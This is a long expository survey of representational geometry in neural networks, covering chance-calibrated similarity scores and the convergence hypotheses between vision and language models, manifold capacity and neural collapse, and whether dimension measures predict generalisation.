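The highest similarity score between two models tends to rise with their depth, even by chance. Researchers don't know in advance which layers will match, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. More comparisons tend to produce a higher maximum, just as the highest of ten die rolls averages about 5.8, compared with 3.5 for a single roll. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so these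 comparisons are not independent, but adding more of them still tends to raise the highest chance score.

### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues estimate how high a score chance alone would produce by shuffling the captions, much as the RSA test against chance shuffles the stimulus labels. The width and depth of both models stay the same. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the highest, as they did with the real captions.

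They repeat this with 500 different shuffles. Together with the real score, that makes 501 scores, and the 476th from the bottom is the threshold τ. About 95% of the scores are no higher than this. The calibrated score is

calibrated score = (real score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the result is negative. A perfect match still scores 1.

Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.40 with a vision model, and the threshold is 0.20. A larger language model has a CKA of 0.52, but its threshold is 0.36. Both calibrated scores are 0.25, so the apparent improvement came entirely from a higher level of chance. The order of the steps also matters, because in simulations with unrelated layers, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score still favoured deeper models.

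Gröger and colleagues applied the method to the 1,024 Wikipedia items, using all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. For each similarity measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
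| Procrustes (four vision models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKA restricted to shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

After calibration, the correlation with capability fell sharply for the first three measures, which depend on distances across the whole cloud of points, but barely changed for the other two, which depend on which items are close together. All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance, even by CKA, but calibration removed most of the evidence that this overall similarity increases with capability. Comparisons between language models and video models showed the same difference between the two groups of measures.

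Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on a common geometry for the whole cloud. The name refers to Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. Convergence on neighbours is a weaker claim than the Platonic one and would follow from it, since two clouds with identical distances also have identical neighbours.

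They also conclude that networks don't agree on how far apart neighbours are, because a version of CKA that counts only extremely close inputs showed no agreement beyond chance for most pairs of networks. This test may be too strict to reveal much. The raw scores were close to 1 even with shuffled captions, as we would expect if almost no two inputs were close enough to count and each input resembled only itself.

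Gröger and colleagues report whether there is evidence of convergence but don't claim proof, because there is no natural scale for how much similarity counts as convergence. They also caution that the shuffling assumes the items are interchangeable. If many pictures came from the same few articles, for instance, the shuffles would have to take those groups into account. They say the main open question is why networks should match in their neighbours but not in their overall geometry.

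### Did calibration remove a real trend?

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the calibration can hide a real increase in CKA. The highest real score and the highest chance score may come from different layers, because chance scores are higher in layers whose variance is spread over more dimensions.

A small model might have two layers, one that scores 0.40 where chance is 0.10 and one that scores 0.20 where chance is also 0.20. Calibrating the maximum score against the higher chance level gives (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.25. In a larger model, the first layer's score rises to 0.50 and its chance level stays at 0.10, while the second layer's score and chance level both rise to 0.45. The calibrated maximum falls to (0.50 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or 0.09, although the first layer's score, calibrated alone, would have risen from 0.33 to 0.44.

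Shi and colleagues found that calibrating CKA against its chance level reversed its trend with model size in the LLaMA-1 family, where the correlation went from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend vanished in BLOOMZ, and the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA. The trend survived in Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the chance level. When they calibrated the scores at a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end, larger models still tended to score higher in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

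The evidence for a global trend is thin, though. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant result. The trends also depend on clipping extreme activations, which Huh and colleagues do before rescaling each activation vector to the same length. Without the clipping, the BLOOMZ trend in the middle layers went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual nearest neighbours. These reversals are a problem for both the Aristotelian and Platonic hypotheses.

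### Neighbours, trees and distances

Unlike mutual nearest neighbours, CKA covers the whole cloud and uses the sizes of the distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests which of these differences matters by comparing minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. It covers the whole cloud, but two trees can match even if their links have different lengths.

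Using the same 204 pairs and the same calibration, they found that the share of matching links generally rose with capability. They then required the lengths of the matching links to agree as well, giving each link the weight

w = exp(−|log(length in network A / length in network B)| / t),

after rescaling the distances in each network. With t = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one network counts for about 0.39 of a full match. At this setting the trees kept 35% of their original score, and nearest neighbours kept 39%. Some loss is inevitable under a stricter rule. The more informative result is that stricter rules also flattened the trend with capability, at both scales. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

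Shi and colleagues' evidence for the global part is weaker than it looks, because their tree score mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. Every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and they found that such links make up about 88% of those that the vision and language models share. The remaining links, which connect the neighbourhoods, matched more often than chance, but they could not establish that these links match more often in larger models.

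### How local are the neighbourhoods?

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the collection, which may not be very local. If a collection contains only two cars, each is likely to be the other's neighbour in any reasonable network. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with much larger collections. When there are more cars, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car photographed in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in a language model might be a caption about the same make of car, so the two could differ even though both are sensible.

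With k fixed at 10, the score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. When k was set to 1% of the collection, the score stayed about the same. Shi and colleagues point out that keeping k fixed in a larger collection means examining finer distinctions, so part of the fall is an effect of scale. The fall still matters, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Vision and language models seem to agree about broad categories but disagree about finer distinctions on which models of the same kind largely agree.

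Longer captions closed only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, but agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, it reached 83–92% of the agreement between different vision models. Measured by RSA, which gives more weight to the full ordering of distances, it reached only 51–58%.

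Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the original study. Plotted against scores on benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models' agreement with vision models levelled off instead of continuing the old trend. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) say they think poor captions partly explain this. With short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46. With careful human descriptions of other pictures, it was 0.66, both before and after calibration. When they had a language model cut these descriptions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

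In the same experiment, performance on grade-school mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with agreement. Herbst and colleagues suggest that agreement with vision is related to knowledge about the world, not to every ability. With good captions, the nearest-neighbour scores passed 0.3, higher than those of CLIP, a model whose image and text encoders are trained together. Models that process the same kind of data scored about 0.5. These results are again based on ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so they support broad agreement but don't answer the objection about fine distinctions.

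### What would convergence show?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers don't agree on what networks converge to. Part of the difficulty is that "the same representation" can mean different things. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) compares two extremes. If we ignore any difference that an invertible linear transformation can remove, sufficiently wide layers match almost automatically, as Kornblith and colleagues proved for CCA, but if we require equal distances, models with different widths and training goals generally won't match. The hypothesis that networks converge is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies which differences count.

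Even a clear match between networks might reflect their design more than the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to the transformer design. Width may explain some of the higher figure, since Gröger and colleagues found that raw CKA between unrelated random networks rises as the networks get wider. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three language models that process text from left to right with one that uses context from both directions. The three had different makers and training data, but CKA rated them as more similar to each other than to the fourth. The mutual nearest neighbours measure did not separate the two designs.

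Shared biases in the training data could also cause networks to converge. In the idealised argument, networks learn how often things occur together in their data, which depends on what people choose to photograph and write about. If people tend to photograph and write about cows on grass, a vision model and a language model can agree about cows without either having learned how most cows live. Agreement between networks trained on data from independent sources, including data that people did not select, would better support the claim about reality.

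Convergence would be useful even if it came from shared data. Huh and colleagues cite work in which a single linear map from a vision model into a language model was enough for the combined system to describe pictures and answer questions about them. The language model could therefore use information from the vision model, but this doesn't show that the two models computed that information in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the models may agree mainly on easy features. *Convergence Without Understanding* finds that language models with similar representations of their inputs can still reason differently.

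A matching geometry also doesn't settle what the networks represent. Two networks might both have a cluster that contains horses and the occasional cow seen in poor light. The cluster might represent horses, in which case the cows are mistakes, or anything that looks roughly like a horse, in which case they aren't. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations like those behind the Platonic hypothesis can't solve it, and suggests looking at how networks use their representations in tasks. For example, if a network went on to predict that the cow would gallop off with a rider, we would have some reason to think it had mistaken the cow for a horse.

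## How do layers pull categories apart?

An image classifier has to separate the cluster of horses from the clusters of other animals. Its last step is a set of linear readouts, one for each class, so the layer before it has to place the class manifolds where flat boundaries can separate them. The classes aren't arranged this way in pixel space. A photograph of a brown horse in a field may have more pixels in common with one of a brown cow in the same field than with one of a white horse on a beach, so the layers in between have to rearrange the points that represent the images.

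### Crumpled sheets

DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, describe the same problem in the brain. About a million nerve cells carry each glimpse from the eye, so a glimpse is one point in a space with about a million dimensions. A face produces a different point whenever it turns, comes closer or moves into the shade. If it only turns left and right and up and down, its points form a strongly curved two-dimensional surface. DiCarlo and Cox compare the surfaces for two faces, Joe's and Sam's, to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The surfaces don't cross, so the activity contains enough information to tell Joe from Sam, but no flat boundary separates the two surfaces.

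DiCarlo and Cox proposed that the visual cortex untangles these surfaces in stages. In one experiment, linear readouts from about 200 neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT) could identify an object's category despite changes in its position and size. More elaborate decoders did little better. The same linear readouts failed on a simulated population of equal size from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. DiCarlo and Cox therefore see the difficulty of recognition as mainly a matter of how information is represented, not of missing information.

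Flattening the two sheets would untangle them, and so would shrinking each to a point. Textbook-ideal IT neurons, which respond to Joe however he is turned, would shrink his sheet to a point. Real IT neurons tolerate only limited changes in position. DiCarlo and Cox argue that this is an advantage rather than a defect, because flattening a sheet preserves information about which way the face is turned, which shrinking it to a point would lose.

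### Two points per dimension

"Untangled" is so far a yes-or-no matter. To measure degrees of it, researchers start with single points. Suppose we scatter P points at random in N dimensions and label each one plus or minus by tossing a coin. In 1965 Cover worked out the probability that some flat boundary through the origin separates the pluses from the minuses:

p = [C(P − 1, 0) + C(P − 1, 1) + … + C(P − 1, N − 1)] / 2ᴾ⁻¹,

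where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This is the same as the probability of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 coin tosses. For four points in a plane, it is the probability of fewer than two heads in three tosses, which is ½.

In 100 dimensions, a boundary almost certainly exists for 150 points, half the time for 200, and less than 0.1% of the time for 250. The change gets sharper as the number of dimensions grows, but it always comes at P = 2N, so a linear classifier has a capacity of two points per dimension.

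Manifold capacity replaces the points with class manifolds. All the dogs now share one label, so the boundary must keep every one of them on the correct side. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) gives the range of possible values. If every class has shrunk to a point, the capacity is 2 classes per dimension, as before. If each of the P classes consists of M images with nothing in common, the boundary has to classify M × P unrelated points, and the capacity falls to 2/M.

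### Squeezing the classes into fewer dimensions

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, typically measured 50 photographs from each of 10 classes in a layer of 512 units. By Cover's formula, a flat boundary can separate these 500 points in 512 dimensions however they are labeled, so being able to separate the classes in the full layer is not evidence that the network has pulled them apart.

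A better test is how much we can squeeze the layer before separation fails. A random projection does the squeezing. It resembles the shadow of a three-dimensional object on a wall, with the lamp in a random place, except that it might go from 512 dimensions to 30. We project all the points, label each class plus or minus at random, and check whether a flat boundary exists. After many repetitions we know how often 30 dimensions are enough, and we can then try a larger or smaller number. The critical dimension, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions in which separation succeeds at least half the time. Manifold capacity is

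α = P / N_crit.

N_crit would be 5 if each of the ten classes were a single point, and about 250 if the photographs were shuffled. A trained layer's N_crit falls between these values.

Most of the random labels describe groupings that nobody wants, such as cats, lorries and ships against everything else. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) uses such random tasks as a general measure of how well separated the objects are. A researcher with a narrower question can instead test only the labels that set one class against all the others.

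### Anchor points

Finding N_crit by trial and error is slow and doesn't explain its value, but there is also a formula. We draw a random vector t, with one normally distributed number of variance 1 for each unit, and label each class plus or minus at random. We reverse the sign of every activation vector in the minus classes. Then we find the weighted sum of all the activation vectors, with no negative weights, that is closest to t. N_crit is the average squared length of that sum over many draws, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets larger.

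If P points lie at right angles to each other, then t (after the sign change) has a positive component along each one half the time. A point contributes an average of 1 when that component is positive and nothing when it is negative, so P points contribute P/2, which matches Cover's two points per dimension. A class that stretches without limit in D directions contributes D + ½, because the sum can match t exactly in all of those directions. Wide classes that vary in many directions therefore need more dimensions to separate.

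In each draw, the closest sum uses a weighted average of each class's members, called the class's anchor point. Anchor points play the same role as support vectors in ordinary classification, because the boundary's weights are a weighted sum of them. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a class of vases has one anchor point when the boundary must separate it from cabbages and a different one when it must separate it from birdhouses. Over many draws, the anchor points cover the parts of the class that constrain boundaries, and members deep inside the cloud matter little.

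### Dimension, radius and utility

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, use a framework called GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), which turns the anchor points into three measures. It first splits each anchor point into a centre, which is the average of that class's anchor points, and a remainder, which changes from draw to draw. It then calculates three averages. The first, a, is the squared length from the formula above, so a = N_crit. The average b is the same calculation with the remainders alone. The average c is a reduced version of b, and the farther the centres are from the origin compared with the size of the remainders, the smaller it is. The measures are

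effective dimension D = b / P,

effective radius R = √[c / (b − c)],

effective utility Ψ = c / a.

From the definition of R, 1 + R⁻² equals b/c. Multiplying by Ψ gives b/a, and dividing P·D (which is b) by that gives a. So

N_crit = P·D / [Ψ(1 + R⁻²)].

The formula is true by definition, so its fit to a network is not evidence for anything. The claim that D and R measure dimension and radius does need evidence. For randomly placed spheres, they equal the spheres' dimension and radius. In simulated clouds with known dimensions and radii, the 2025 paper found that both measures followed the true values.

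Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points vary. It depends on the task of separating classes, whereas intrinsic dimension depends only on the cloud. Effective radius is the size of that variation relative to the class centre's distance from the origin. The table applies the formula to ten classes.

| D | R | Ψ | Dimensions needed | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
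| 10 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | about 5 | about 2 |

Halving the radius of the class manifolds cuts the dimensions needed from 50 to 20, and so does reducing their effective dimension from 10 to 4. As Chung and Abbott point out, two layers can therefore have equal capacity but different geometry, with one making its class manifolds smaller and the other making them flatter.

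The last row shows why the formula includes utility. With a radius of 0.1 and a utility of 1, the formula would give one dimension for ten classes. But even ten single points need five dimensions, so utility has to fall to about 0.2. A low utility means that the layer kept shrinking its classes after shrinking stopped making them much easier to separate.

### From pixels to the last layer

Cohen and colleagues used an earlier version of this theory to track classes through the layers of image classifiers, including AlexNet from 2012 and the deeper VGG-16. They took 50 ImageNet classes at a time and sampled 4,096 units from each layer. In one set of tests, they used only the 10% of images that AlexNet had recognised most confidently, about 100 per class.

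Capacity rose from layer to layer, with most of the increase near the end. In AlexNet, effective dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last layer before the output, and radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. If we put these figures into the formula with a utility of 1, capacity rises from about 0.02 to about 0.13. The starting value is what we would expect for 100 unrelated images (2/100), so a linear readout of the pixels separates classes about as well as it would separate random groups of images.

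Most of the gain in capacity came from a fourfold drop in the dimension of the class manifolds. When Cohen and colleagues replaced the manifolds with balls of the same dimension but kept the radius at its value in the pixel layer, the balls still had 55% of the true capacity in the last layers. Changing only the radius had little effect. Lower correlation between the centres of different classes also helped.

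Two controls make it likely that training produced this geometry. An untrained AlexNet with random weights barely improved capacity. In the trained network, shuffling the images among the classes removed the improvement, so the network hadn't simply made all images easier to separate.

The network's operations consistently helped separate the categories only in combination and with trained weights. Replacing negative activities with zero usually reduced the radius and the correlations between centres but raised the dimension. Pooling, which keeps only the largest activity in each small patch, reduced the radius and dimension but usually raised the correlations. These mixed effects may be why it is so hard to say what an individual layer contributes.

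The researchers also made smoother manifolds by shifting or slanting a single picture a little at a time. AlexNet's first layer already removed much of the variation from shifts, as expected from a layer that applies the same filters everywhere. Reducing the variation among different photographs of pandas took the whole network.

### Lazy and rich learning

An untrained network barely separates its classes, yet in lazy learning a network learns a task while its hidden layers hardly change. Chizat and colleagues produced this effect in 2019 by multiplying a network's output by a large constant. If the constant is 1,000, the unmultiplied output has to rise by only 0.001 to raise the final output by 1, so tiny changes to the weights are enough. With a small constant, the weights have to change much more, and the result is rich learning, which reorganises the hidden layers.

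In the 2025 paper, Chou and colleagues varied this constant to train networks at settings from lazy to rich. They used image classifiers and small networks with one hidden layer that had to classify artificial clouds of points. Accuracy on new data improved at both extremes, but richer training gave the last hidden layer a higher capacity.

They compared capacity with several older measures on the small networks. Accuracy is a poor guide because lazy networks can become accurate too. The distance the weights have moved measures how much a network has changed, but not whether the change helps with the task. Another measure uses CKA to compare the layer's similarity table with an ideal table based only on the labels. Capacity distinguished the settings of the dial better than any of these. In a second test, they fixed the dial and varied the difficulty of the input clouds, so some networks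 started with better separated classes. Capacity ranked the starting points correctly, whereas the CKA comparison ranked them in the wrong order.

Chou and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified network after one training step, a larger step always gives higher capacity, and higher capacity always means higher accuracy. The proof assumes random inputs, a fixed readout and infinitely wide layers. I find the experiments more persuasive than the theorem, although the comparison with older measures used artificial data in which each class was a neat cloud of points.

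Measuring capacity also corrected an earlier interpretation of some recurrent networks, which process a signal over time by feeding their activity back into themselves. The networks were trained to decide which of two noisy signals was stronger. Earlier work had found that networks whose initial weights contained few independent patterns changed more during training, and had called their learning richer. Chou and colleagues found that all the networks finished with about the same capacity, and that the ones that changed most had simply started with the worst separation. Their final geometry also had a larger radius and a smaller dimension than that of the others.

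### Stages of learning

We can use the same measures to track one network through training, but we need two more to interpret the results. Centre alignment is high when the centres of different classes lie in similar directions from the origin, which makes the classes harder to separate. Axis alignment is high when different classes vary along the same directions, which makes them easier to separate, just as it is easier to slide a card between two parallel sheets of paper than between two that cross.

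In VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, training on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 soon brought accuracy close to its final level, but the geometry kept changing. Chou and colleagues distinguish at least four stages:

1. Clustering: the class manifolds shrink.
2. Structuring: the alignment between them increases.
3. Separating: the alignment decreases again and the manifolds move apart.
4. Stabilising: the alignment of the centres falls further.

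Accuracy alone would not have revealed most of these changes. However, the researchers rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, so their plot shows the order of the changes but not their size, and a late stage could be a very small adjustment.

In the small networks, moderately rich training reduced both radius and dimension. In very rich training, both fell at first, but then the radius grew again while the dimension kept falling. So "richer" does not fully describe what a network has learned, even when we know that its capacity went up.

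### Neural collapse

If clustering went as far as it could, each class would end up as a single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that classifiers approach this state late in training, when the variation within each class almost vanishes in the last hidden layer. They called it neural collapse. Chou and colleagues (2026) measure it with a score called NC1. For each direction in which the class centres differ, they divide the variance within classes by the variance between centres, then add up these ratios and divide by the number of classes.

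Suppose the centres of ten classes differ in nine directions, and in each direction the variance is 4 between centres and 1 within classes. NC1 is then (9 × ¼) / 10, or 0.225. If every class shrinks around its centre to a tenth of its width, the variance within classes drops to 0.01 and NC1 to about 0.002.

A fully collapsed layer has a utility of zero and the highest possible capacity, 2 classes per dimension, or half a dimension per class. AlexNet was far from collapsed, with a capacity of 0.13, or nearly eight dimensions per class.

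Collapse is ideal for telling apart the classes in the training data, but DiCarlo and Cox warned against it because if all images of a face map to one point, the representation loses which way the face is turned. Researchers disagree about whether this harms a network that is later given new classes. If collapse is nearly complete, the little variance left within a class may still be readable, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

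### What capacity leaves out

Researchers must choose the categories before they can measure a layer's capacity. The same layer might separate dogs from cats very well and healthy dogs from sick ones very badly, and measuring its capacity for kinds of animal would not reveal the second fact. Capacity also depends on which images represent each category. Cohen and colleagues measured higher capacities for the images that AlexNet recognised confidently than for whole classes, partly because those sets were smaller and less varied. Capacities from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies used the same number of images per class, chosen in the same way.

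The restriction to flat boundaries makes sense for the last hidden layer, where the classifier uses linear readouts, but less sense in the middle of a network. There, the next layer may easily separate classes that no flat boundary can separate yet, such as one ring inside another. Low capacity in an early layer shows only that later layers still have to make the classes easier to separate with a flat boundary.

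Capacity also doesn't reveal which features separate the classes. One classifier might tell cows from camels by the animals' shapes and another by the grass or sand in the background, yet their class manifolds could have the same dimension, radius and utility. Similarly, the pixel network of Dujmović and colleagues matched the geometry of an ordinary classifier.

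## Can geometry predict how well a network will generalise?

A network generalises if it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. These inputs may resemble the training data, such as new photographs of horses for a network trained on horses, or they may be out-of-distribution, such as photographs of aircraft for the same network. Developers can estimate performance on similar inputs by setting aside part of their data as a test set. They often can't do this for out-of-distribution inputs, because they don't yet know what the network will have to handle. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs of poor generalisation in the geometry of the data that developers do have. Most of the proposed signs are measures of dimensionality.

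### Two ways to count dimensions

A cloud of activation vectors in a layer of 512 units could vary in 512 independent directions, but it usually varies far more in some than in others. The participation ratio turns this unevenness into one number. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the independent directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), it is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

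Three equal variances give 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 6²/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

The participation ratio counts straight directions, so it overestimates the intrinsic dimension of curved shapes. If the activity of two neurons forms a ring, with equal variance in both directions, the participation ratio is 2. But the ring's intrinsic dimension is 1, because a single number specifies where a point lies on it.

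The usual way to estimate intrinsic dimension needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose we draw a ball around a point that just reaches the second neighbour. If the points lie evenly, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside. A ball of half the radius contains half the length on a line, a quarter of the area on a surface, and 1/2ᵈ of the volume in d dimensions. The chance that the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first is therefore ½ on a line, ¼ on a surface and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Given the ratios for N points, the most likely value of d is

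d = N / [sum of ln(r₂/r₁) over all the points].

For example, ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.5 give a dimension of about 1.9. In 100 dimensions, the second neighbour is typically only 1% farther away than the first, so the estimate depends on tiny differences in distance.

### The rise and fall across layers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied this estimator to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Using 500 pictures from each of seven large categories, they found that the dimension generally rose in the early layers and then fell. Its peak was between 100 and 120 in the VGG networks and the ResNets, another family of deep classifiers. They treat values above about 20 as lower bounds, because the method underestimates high dimensions.

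"Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks" estimated the dimension of the last hidden layer in 14 networks, using about 2,000 training images from all the categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 for the deepest ResNet to about 25 for AlexNet, in layers of 512 to 4,096 units. Networks with a lower dimension made fewer errors on test images, with a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error. This suggested that developers could judge a network without a test set. However, the 14 networks came from only a few families, and the deeper, newer ones tended to have both lower dimension and lower error, so better design could explain both.

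Two controls linked the pattern to learning. In an untrained network, the dimension stayed nearly flat from layer to layer. In a small network that had memorised handwritten digits with shuffled labels, the dimension grew through the second half of the network. The clouds were also curved, despite their low dimension. In VGG-16's last hidden layer, the estimated dimension was about 18, but accounting for 90% of the variance took about 200 straight directions.

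The rise in the early layers can't be a rise in the true intrinsic dimension, though. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, point out that nearly all standard layers can stretch distances only by a limited factor. Such a layer can crumple a sheet or flatten it into a line, but it can't turn the sheet into a solid block. The true dimension therefore can't increase from layer to layer. For language models it is zero in every layer, because a finite vocabulary produces only separate points.

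One of Ansuini and colleagues' own experiments shows how wrong an estimate of dimension can be. They brightened each picture of a digit by a random amount. This gave the pictures an extra way to vary, so the true dimension can't have fallen. But the estimate dropped from about 13 to about 3, because the differences in brightness were much larger than the other differences between the pictures.

Schulte and Rügamer found that, in three language models, the estimates correlated with a measure of how evenly the variance is spread across linear directions. The estimates may therefore have more in common with the participation ratio than with intrinsic dimension. Their correlation with test accuracy still holds, because they can predict accuracy whatever they measure. But it no longer supports the explanation that good networks compress their data onto surfaces of lower and lower dimension.

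### Dimension in language models

The estimates for language models look much like those for image classifiers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that dimension peaks at 19 to 22 in six models whose layers had 768 to 2,048 units. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds the peak in the middle layers of several larger models, some of which have a second peak near the end. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds that Llama models with a lower dimension in the last layer tended to be more accurate, but describes dimension as only a "weak proxy" for generalisation.

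Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed models during training. They used the effective rank, a relative of the participation ratio. If pᵢ is the share of the variance in direction i, it is

effective rank = exp[−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)].

For example, a representation with variances of 4, 1 and 1 along its principal directions has an effective rank of about 2.4. In the OLMo and Pythia models, the effective rank collapsed at first, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again. During the growth, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. Accuracy on factual questions improved mainly during the later shrinkage. The training loss fell almost steadily throughout, with no sign of these stages.

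The directions with little variance were still useful. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in one OLMo model, its accuracy on science questions fell from 97% to 16%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, it stayed at 97%. Variance was also a poor guide to importance in Lampinen and colleagues' two-feature networks.

A larger controlled study found that dimension is not a dependable predictor. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models with different sizes, amounts of text and training settings. They measured the effective rank of the weights that turn the last activation vector into a score for each possible next token. The best models often had a high rank, but so did some bad ones. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss,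 the rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. A model's ordinary loss predicted its performance on text from other sources, such as programming languages, better than the rank did.

Training settings explain part of this. Processing more examples before each weight update consistently raised the rank but didn't reliably improve the model. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation that some small Pythia models get worse late in training because their rank collapses. They trained an OLMo model whose rank fell very low, but it didn't get worse late in training. Measures of the last layer's activations didn't predict performance either. They recommend comparing geometry only between models with matched training settings.

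### Same classes, new classes

Chou and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They trained several kinds of image classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using two training algorithms and varying the initial learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the penalty on large weights and the random starting weights for each design. Every network classified over 99% of the training images and between 88% and 95% of the test images correctly.

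They then froze the networks and trained a new linear readout on the last hidden layer to recognise the 100 different classes of CIFAR-100. Performance varied widely, even among networks with almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted performance on the new task only weakly and inconsistently.

Measures of the class manifolds did better, although Chou and colleagues calculated them from CIFAR-10 images alone. Networks with a low effective dimension and a low effective utility, the measures based on anchor points, tended to do badly on the new classes. The result held across several network sizes and both training algorithms, and when shrunken ImageNet images replaced CIFAR-100. The ordinary participation ratio of each class was also a strong predictor, but a neural collapse score was less consistent.

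A low effective dimension is a warning sign even though it makes the familiar classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks have overspecialised. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them needs few features, and may have few others to use when the task changes. This remains a hypothesis, because the experiment didn't measure which features the networks used. The rule applies only to networks that have already learned their original task, because untrained networks have a very high dimension but generalise poorly.

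### Testing the markers on published networks

To test the markers outside their own experiments, Chou and colleagues used 20 network designs from the public library of the software package PyTorch. Each design comes with an older and a newer set of trained weights, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. They predicted that the set with both higher effective dimension and higher utility would transfer better. They made no prediction if the two markers disagreed or the differences were smaller than the measurement error.

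The effect can be large. In a small network from the RegNet family of image classifiers, the newer weights raise ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lower the effective dimension from 11.4 to 9.2 and the utility from 0.935 to 0.908. With a new linear readout, switching to the newer weights lowers accuracy from 40% to 23% at identifying types of aircraft and from 54% to 40% at identifying models of car.

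Chou and colleagues tested each pair of weights on nine new datasets, including flowers, food, textures and skin lesions. The markers' predictions were correct in 92 of the 126 comparisons (73%). Chou and colleagues write that 15 designs had a prediction, but their results table lists 14, which matches the total of 126.

The paper compares this with 37% for the usual rule of choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy. That is 67 out of 180, so it appears to cover all 20 designs, including those for which the markers made no prediction. Recounting from the table gives a comparison on the same 14 pairs.

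| Rule for choosing between two sets of weights | Right, out of 126 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 | 73% |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy | 40 | 32% |
| Always the older weights | 85 | 67% |

The usual rule does even worse on these pairs than the paper reports, and is wrong two times in three. The reverse rule, always choosing the older weights, does nearly as well as the markers. This rule and the markers give different answers for only one design, a WideResNet, for which the markers pointed to the newer weights and were right on eight of nine datasets. That pair accounts for the markers' whole advantage of seven comparisons.

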